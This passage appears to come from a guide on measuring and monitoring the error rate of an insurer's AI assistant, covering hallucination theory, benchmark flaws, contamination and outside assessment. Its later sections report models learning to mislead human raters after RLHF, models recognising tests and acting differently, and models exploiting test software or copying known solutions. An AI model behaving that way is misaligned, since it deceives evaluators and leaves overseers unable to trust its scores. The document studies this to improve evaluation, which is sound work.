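$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

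Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies on the "is it valid?" task. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

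Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They imagine testing it on a mixture of half true statements from the training distribution and half random errors. If the classifier accepts false statements, the model gives each of them a fairly high probability and will sometimes write them. The classifier can also fail by rejecting true statements that have very low probabilities. If such statements make up 10% of the training text, about 10% of a calibrated model's output will also be statements with probabilities that low. There are too few true ones to fill that 10%, so most of them will be false. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up half the mixture.

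A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of acceptable to wrong answers, $|V|/|E|$, is about 0.5%. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, we should expect at least 19.5% of the birthday statements it writes to be false.

Models classify spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can learn a birthday only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once. If a clerk reads 1,000 letters and 200 of them are each the only letter on their subject, about a fifth of future letters will probably be about new subjects. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least about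 20% of them. The exact bound subtracts several corrections. One is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion, so the result matters mainly for very large training sets.

Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spells out the word and reliably finds one. Working out that five weeks is longer than 30 days is a similar problem, so a reasoning model should do better at it. But reasoning cannot recover a clause that the search didn't return. The model then has only its training to rely on, and can at best supply terms typical of home policies.

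### Why later training has not removed the problem

After the first stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers also choose and tune models by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

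A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, shows what this kind of scoring hides. It covers two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows apply penalties for wrong answers to the same results:

| Result per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
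| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

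$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70% its expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty rises to 9, and the expected score at 80% falls to $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point. The model should now answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. At 95% its expected score is 0.5 points.

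Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such penalties, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when there is one. They also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The four models answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with the scoring stated in each prompt. They abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but still too little. All four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The negative scores also mean that, excluding abstentions, more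 than 25% of each model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9.

SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, such as the years in which a Mexican politician was vice president, so these rates are weak evidence about questions that a policy document answers. But they suggest that an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" will not by itself keep the assistant within its limit.

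### Objections to the theory

One difficulty is defining a fact. In an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is something that the training documents can contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper lets any set of statements count as errors, but it assumes that the training text contains none of them. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text would only raise the hallucination rate.

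Researchers also disagree about how much benchmarks are to blame. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites DeVilling's argument that training on human ratings rewards a model for sounding sure, whether or not it has good grounds. If DeVilling is right, new scoring rules would leave part of the incentive in place, because raters would still prefer confident answers. Three of the four people who made the benchmark argument worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on the whole field's tests. That does not affect the proofs, but the claim about incentives rests on weaker evidence. The Nature experiment shows that stated penalties give better scores to a technique that reduces errors, but it can't show that companies would change how they train their models.

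*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training models to decline to answer when their confidence was low, and reports results that support several of the theory's hypotheses.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") treat all errors alike, so misstating the excess by £10 counts the same as wrongly promising to pay for a flooded house. They warn that search does not solve the problem, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle a question.

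### Answering more or erring less

Abstaining makes work for the insurer too, because every "please call us" sends a policyholder to the claims team. Suppose the assistant attaches a perfectly calibrated confidence score to each answer. Of the week's 10,000 questions, 8,000 get answers scored at 99.8%, 1,500 at 97% and 500 at 80%.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
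|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 161 | 1.61% | 0 |
| 90% | 9,500 | 61 | 0.64% | 400 |
| 99% | 8,000 | 16 | 0.20% | 1,855 |

Without a confidence threshold, the assistant fails its 1% requirement. A threshold of 90% brings it well within the requirement but adds 500 calls. A threshold of 99% prevents another 45 errors but withholds 1,455 more right answers, so the assistant would fail if the insurer also required it to answer 90% of questions. The 1% requirement applies to the average, so the insurer does not need 99% confidence in every answer.

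The table holds only if the confidence figures are accurate. If the assistant reported 99% confidence on the 500 hardest questions, neither threshold would catch the 100 errors among them.

The proof uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well a model's probabilities match its training text. A model that is well calibrated in that sense must sometimes generate falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable for a finished system, since a model can abstain. Further training can also disturb calibration. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

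The insurer can check the assistant's calibration without asking it for confidence figures, by running the same test questions at several stated confidence thresholds and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At a threshold of 90%, at least 90% of the answers given should be right, and the assistant should abstain more often than at 75%.

Paying for a more accurate model may not help with this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination* found that, among several frontier models, the more accurate ones were not better calibrated, and that a model with only 4 billion parameters was about as well calibrated as they were. The comparison may favour the small model, because recognising a subject it knows nothing about is easier than judging partial knowledge.

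### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

As with insurance policies, the right answer to a question about voting rules is in an official document and depends on details such as dates and addresses, and a person who gets it wrong may find out too late. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of chatbots on such questions before the US midterm elections.

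The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and its founder describes the design in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

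In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Such an answer would not look wrong to a voter who did not already know the date.

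Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed whether the test had measured its product. A company spokesperson said the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that an internal comparison had found similar answers through the API and the web. OpenAI also objected, but to a separate experiment in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

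Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because services offered under the same model name can use different instructions, filters and search tools. Without the details of the internal comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the interface made. The insurer's assistant, however, calls a model through an API, so a test of the supplier's own chat website would measure the wrong product for the insurer.

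The test also counted non-answers. Among voting questions asked in both languages, 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. Leaving these out of the error rate would make the Spanish service look better than it is.

Other election tests in 2026 produced very different figures. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Follow-up tests for States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found no errors from two models in three states, but CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in those tests were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A grader who checks only what an answer contains will miss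 what it leaves out, which could be an exclusion.

### Checking answers without a reference

The insurer can check each claim in an answer against the retrieved passages, usually with a judge model, but it has to allow for the judge's own mistakes. This check can catch the invented law and the misquoted 60 days, but not the retrieval error, because that answer agrees with everything the search returned. Checking against the whole policy would catch that error too, but it takes longer and costs more per answer.

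Sources can also be wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, some of which appeared to be partly AI-generated. Checking those answers against their sources would not have caught the errors. The insurer has fewer documents and controls them all, so its main risk of this kind is an old policy left in the search index.

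Another approach is to ask the same question more than once. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks a fact often gives incompatible answers on different runs because no stable belief lies behind them. In their SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model write two answers, judge whether they agreed, and abstain if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right.

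How many wrong answers a second run exposes depends on why the assistant is wrong. If it promises cover for the burst pipe by chance in 3% of runs, a second run exposes 97% of those errors, but it also causes 2.9% of all answers to be withheld even though they were correct. If the search has missed the exclusion and the assistant promises cover in 95% of runs, a second run exposes only 5% of the errors.

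In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a finer version that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the method gave the wrong one the higher score 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. The models tested are now old, and the method does not address errors that a model makes consistently. Generating many answers also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

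Asking the model how confident it is costs much less. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this on 200 private multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones, so the insurer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

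Confidence may also be least useful for detecting the errors that matter most here. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence stayed high throughout when models hallucinated and was lowest when their reasoning failed. A confidence threshold might therefore catch a miscount of holiday days more often than an invented law.

### When people check the answers

Human reviewers can in principle find every kind of error, because they can look up the whole policy. Reading all 10,000 answers at three minutes each would take 500 hours a week, the work of more than 13 full-time staff. A random sample of 300 takes 15 hours and would contain about three of the week's 100 errors. The sample helps the insurer estimate the error rate, but the other 97 or so errors still reach policyholders unless something else stops them.

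Reviewers also miss errors in answers that read well. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Training on human ratings can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human ratings, the model was no better at answering questions about a text, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1%. This matters for the insurer because a reviewer with three minutes per answer works under a similar time limit.

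A reviewer who reads the question, finds the deciding clause and writes down a verdict before opening the assistant's answer is less likely to be persuaded by it. This takes longer. It may take as long as writing a reference answer, which would raise the time for the weekly sample from 15 hours to 50.

The insurer should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by mixing 50 answers with planted errors into their work. If they find 40, the measured catch rate is 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. If the reviewers behind March's 0.8% error rate missed one error in five, the true error rate was 1%, which left the assistant no margin.

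## Weighing benchmark scores and other outside evidence

Checking the assistant's answers takes many hours, so the insurer has good reason to use tests that others have already run. Buyers of conventional software do this when they accept a supplier's certificate or test records. Those records usually describe the component the buyer will install and the requirements it met. Published evidence about language models rarely describes either. Suppose the insurer's supplier reports that its model scored 96% on an exam for insurance brokers. That score alone cannot establish whether the assistant meets the insurer's 1% error limit, because exam questions may be much harder than policyholders' questions, or just different.

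### What takes the place of a certificate

A buyer of a language model can usually find four kinds of outside evidence:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, a result on a shared set of tasks | Researchers or the supplier | Whether the tasks resemble the buyer's |
| System card, a document on a model's tests and known weaknesses | The supplier | Which tests and settings the supplier chose |
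| Leaderboard, a ranking of many models | A company or research group | Whether the ranked version is the one on sale |
| Outside assessment | Someone who neither built nor runs the system | What the assessor could see, and who paid |

AI companies can be certified to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. But a well-managed supplier can still host a model that overlooks 30-day exclusions.

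Most published tests also cover only the model. The insurer's assistant adds a system prompt, a search step and policy documents, so even a perfect benchmark score is for a different configuration from the one the insurer uses. A supplier can also change the model without changing its name, so the score may be for an earlier version.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A brokers' exam mostly tests whether a model remembers insurance law and terminology, but the assistant has to find the deciding clause in the passages it receives and apply it to a five-week holiday. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

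Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

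For each article, the reviewers recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the designers' claims about the results. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are short school mathematics word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many designers also relied on convenience samples, taking questions from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% used only convenience samples and another 27.0% used them in part, although their recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure.

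Convenience samples can mislead even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. A brokers' exam might likewise contain few questions with missing details or spelling mistakes, because examiners try to write clearly.

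The review has limits, most of which Bean and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the automated screening may have discarded some eligible articles. Most articles had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The percentages are therefore approximate, though the 16% figure is probably one of the more reliable, since it is fairly easy to see whether an article contains a statistical test.

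*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that a review by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, also raises concerns about construct validity, incentives and gaming. Because a high score helps to sell a model, its developer has an incentive to improve the score whether or not the model becomes more useful.

Ulurmak and Kurban also describe an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. In a saturated benchmark, the best models' scores are so close that small differences may come from chance or details of the test set-up. An insurer choosing between models that scored 96% and 97% on such a benchmark should treat them as tied.

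### Measuring the quality of a benchmark

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose three measures of benchmark quality, which they tried on 15 benchmarks and 11 models.

The first is agreement with other benchmarks in the same field. It uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The second, discriminability, measures how well a benchmark separates models:

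$$\text{DS} = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, $\bar{s}$ is their average, and $p$ is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points.

The third measure looks for suspicious questions. Within a family of models, a larger one should usually do better than a smaller one. If $v$ is the share of comparisons in which the larger model fails a question that the smaller one gets right, the score is

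$$\text{CAD} = e^{-12v}$$

A score of 1 means this never happened. SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, scored 0.23, which corresponds to about 12% of comparisons.

| Benchmark | Agreement with others | Discriminability | Larger models do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

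AIME 2024 received the highest combined score of the 15 benchmarks, although it agreed least with the others. This is probably due more to the measures than to AIME itself. The contest has only 30 questions, so one question changes a score by 3.3 points and any difference passes the two-point threshold. Dividing by the average score also favours hard tests, and small models rarely beat larger ones on hard tests.

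None of the three measures establishes construct validity, as benchmarks that share a flaw could also agree with each other. But the insurer could usefully apply the third to its own test set. It would run a large and a small model from one family on the 300 questions, and an underwriter would re-check the reference answer wherever only the small model was marked right.

### Contamination

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which is called contamination. Its score then partly reflects memory.

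Until recently, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired program, and hidden tests are used to check whether its fix works. Because the projects are public, the original repairs can end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that the models remembered it. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.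 The tests for one of these required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI gives examples instead of a total, so nobody can subtract the effect from a model's score. A buyer can look for a second score on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data.

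Past papers for a brokers' exam are probably online, often with answers, so the model may have trained on them. The insurer's logged questions are safer to test with if the insurer keeps them private and its contract bars the supplier from training on them.

### Wrong answer keys

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests to grade a model's code. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three, so a model that fixed only the described fault would fail.

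OpenAI chose these 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed problems still make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems with a faulty key.

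For the insurer, even a much smaller share of wrong keys would be too many. Let $k$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $d$ the share of answers that disagree with the key, and $e$ the true error rate. Every wrong answer either disagrees with the key or matches a wrong key, so $e$ cannot be more than $d + k$. Similar reasoning gives a lower limit:

$$|d - k| \ \le\ e \ \le\ d + k$$

If 3% of the keys are wrong and nobody knows which, the possible results are:

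| Answers that disagree with the key | Lowest possible true error rate | Highest possible true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 3% | 0% | 6% |
| 4% | 1% | 7% |

Whatever the assistant scores on this benchmark, its true error rate could be 3% or higher, so no score can establish that it gets at most 1% of the questions wrong. Asking more questions does not help if the same share of keys is wrong. An assistant that disagrees with the key on only 1% of questions must fail the requirement, because it can score that well only by repeating most of the key's mistakes.

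Re-checking every disagreement would find the wrong keys that the assistant contradicted, but miss the ones it matched. The underwriter and the assistant could easily give the same wrong answer if both used last year's policy.

A better precaution is to have two underwriters write the reference answers separately. If each gets 3% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, they will disagree on 5.8%, or about 17 of 300, which a third person can settle. They will both be wrong on only 0.09%. The precaution adds 50 hours of work and is less effective if a badly written clause misleads both underwriters.

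### Faulty graders

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After reviews by AI agents, a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working in groups of five classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

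Some of the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions, while others were too lenient. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests. "Too lenient" was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random tasks, found that excessive leniency was the most common fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one.

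Leniency helps explain how models could pass 80.3% of the tasks when 30% were broken. Even a model that passed every sound task would need at least ten points from broken ones to reach that score. A lenient grader is more dangerous for the insurer than a strict one, because it would hide misstatements of the cover, while a strict one would only make a good assistant look bad.

Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults, but OpenAI's audit gives its result some support.

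Models can also exploit the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI guards against this by blocking network access and deleting the project history that follows each fault report. It also publishes a dated list of changes to its set-up. A buyer should look for such a list, because without one it cannot tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a different test.

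### Selective reporting

An accurate score can still mislead if its publisher chose it from many. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, so a buyer who chose the model for its ranking would have received a different version. When LMArena added the publicly downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

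Choosing the best of several results raises the reported score even when all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions of a system on 500 questions each, and every version would answer 80% correctly in the long run. The best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average by chance, or somewhat less if the versions tend to fail the same questions. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the effect of choosing it from ten.

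System cards can have the same problem because the supplier decides which benchmarks to include. The insurer can compare the latest card with the previous one and ask about any test that has disappeared. The supplier may have dropped it for a good reason, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its reasons, but a supplier with a disappointing result might not.

### Models that recognise a test

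Research in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. These findings mostly concern safety tests, where a model might refuse a harmful request or follow a rule more carefully because it has recognised the test. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a report by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, in which models exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They caution that such examples come from particular set-ups and do not show how often the behaviour occurs.

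The effect is probably small for questions about burst pipes, because recognising a test does not give the model a policy clause it is missing. It could still matter if a model reasons more carefully about anything that looks like an exam. The easiest precaution is to make test questions indistinguishable from real ones. The insurer can use policyholders' own wording, send the questions through the live assistant at ordinary times, and leave out phrases such as "test case 14".

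### Outside assessors

An outside assessor may see things the insurer cannot, and has less reason than the supplier to present the model favourably. The insurer has to judge whether each assessor has enough access, skill and independence.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), counted over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the department also found that the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited any existing AI assurance certifications, and that assessors struggled to hire people who understood machine learning, law, data governance and technical standards.

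Assessors' access to information was another problem. According to Wiggin (2025), also a law firm, the roadmap left a planned consortium to work out what information assessors need. The UK government also promised a skills framework and an innovation fund. These were plans for building a profession, so an insurer hiring an assessor should ask who accredits it, what its staff have tested before, and what it will be allowed to see.

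*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype process for third-party assessors. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then receives one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the other three reflect how well the system meets accepted practice.

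That lowest grade is useful because it stops assessors from treating an area as satisfactory when they could not examine it. Applied strictly, though, it might be the only grade the insurer's assistant could receive. An assessor could inspect the system prompt, search software and answer logs, but probably not the supplier's weights, filters or training data. Grading each part separately would give the insurer more useful information.

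The evidence that the prototype works is still thin. Members of the research team applied it to two systems, a document-tagging tool that its owner had already retired and a housing-assistance tool still in testing. They interviewed 11 people, none of them from the communities the tools affected. Six experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation. Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

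Assessments can also fail by covering the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. An assessor who checked the insurer's model but not its search step would leave a similar gap.

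Outside evaluators gained better access to the largest AI companies in late 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that outsiders had mostly tested advanced models through external interfaces before release. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

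These assessors study risks such as poorly controlled AI agents inside the companies, so the insurer will learn little about 30-day exclusions from their reports. The reports might still help it judge how carefully a supplier runs its systems.

Assessors' independence is harder to secure than their access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. Many assessors are small and can become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks that assessors keep full editorial control, have no other significant business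 with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large AI developers, says developers may choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. That flexibility helps with security and cost, but it also lets the company under assessment decide what the assessor sees. An insurer that pays for its own assessment has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. It can reduce the conflict by agreeing the scope and fee in advance and having the assessor report directly to the board.

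### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the quickest way to compare models. If the insurer tested 12 candidates on 300 questions each, people would spend 180 hours grading the answers at three minutes apiece. Using published scores to cut the list to three would reduce that to 45 hours. The most relevant scores would come from tests in which models answer from supplied documents. The insurer should keep any model that scores within a few points of the leaders.

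This works because many of the flaws described above affect all the candidates. An error in the answer key lowers every good model's score, so the ranking may still be correct when the scores are wrong. Contamination is an exception, since one model may have been trained on more of the answers than another.

Qian and colleagues' results show that model rankings can be much more stable than scores. When they selected about a third of their benchmark questions and ranked the models again, the order barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93, but the average score of one large Qwen model rose from 63.4% to 81.9%. A buyer could have used either set of questions to choose the better model, but would have got very different estimates of how often that model was wrong.

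### Questions to ask about a score

The insurer needs an error rate as well as a ranking, so it needs to know more about any score it uses to support its 1% claim. CDT (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, which would provide some of that information.

1. **What did the model have to do?** Recalling insurance law for an exam is different from applying a clause in a supplied document.
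2. **Which configuration took the test?** The score should come with a dated model version, system prompt, settings and list of tools. A score for the model alone leaves out the insurer's search step.
3. **How did the testers choose the questions?** An error rate carries over to policyholders only if the questions resemble theirs in subject, difficulty and wording.
4. **What counted as a wrong answer?** A grader that accepts the right decision with the wrong excess is too lenient for the insurer's requirement, and non-answers need a separate count.
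5. **How often are the key and the grader wrong?** If the answer is unknown, or is anywhere near 1%, the score cannot support a 1% claim.
6. **Could the model have seen the questions or recognised the test?** Private, recent questions in ordinary wording make both less likely.
7. **Which results did the publisher leave out?** The insurer should ask how many versions and benchmarks the supplier tried, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the test.

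The brokers' exam fails on the first question, so the insurer can rule it out as evidence for the 1% claim without working through the others. It can still use the 96% as one reason to shortlist the model.

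## Detecting drift after release

The insurer has now chosen a model, tested the assistant and put it on its website. Conventional monitoring checks whether the server responds, how long it takes and how many requests return errors. It seldom checks whether the answers are still right, because a premium calculator's answers change only when someone changes the code or the tariff.

The assistant's answers can get worse while all those measurements stay normal. Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves or how well it suits its use, whether or not its owner has changed anything.

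### Four kinds of drift

Drift can start with the supplier, the insurer, the policyholders or the outside world, and each needs a different signal.

| What changes | Example | Signal most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model or serving | An update makes the model more agreeable | Different responses to fixed requests |
| The insurer's prompt, settings or documents | An instruction to be brief cuts exclusions out of answers | The insurer's change records and a rerun of saved test questions |
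| Policyholders' questions | A cold winter brings more questions about empty homes | The mix of topics in the logs |
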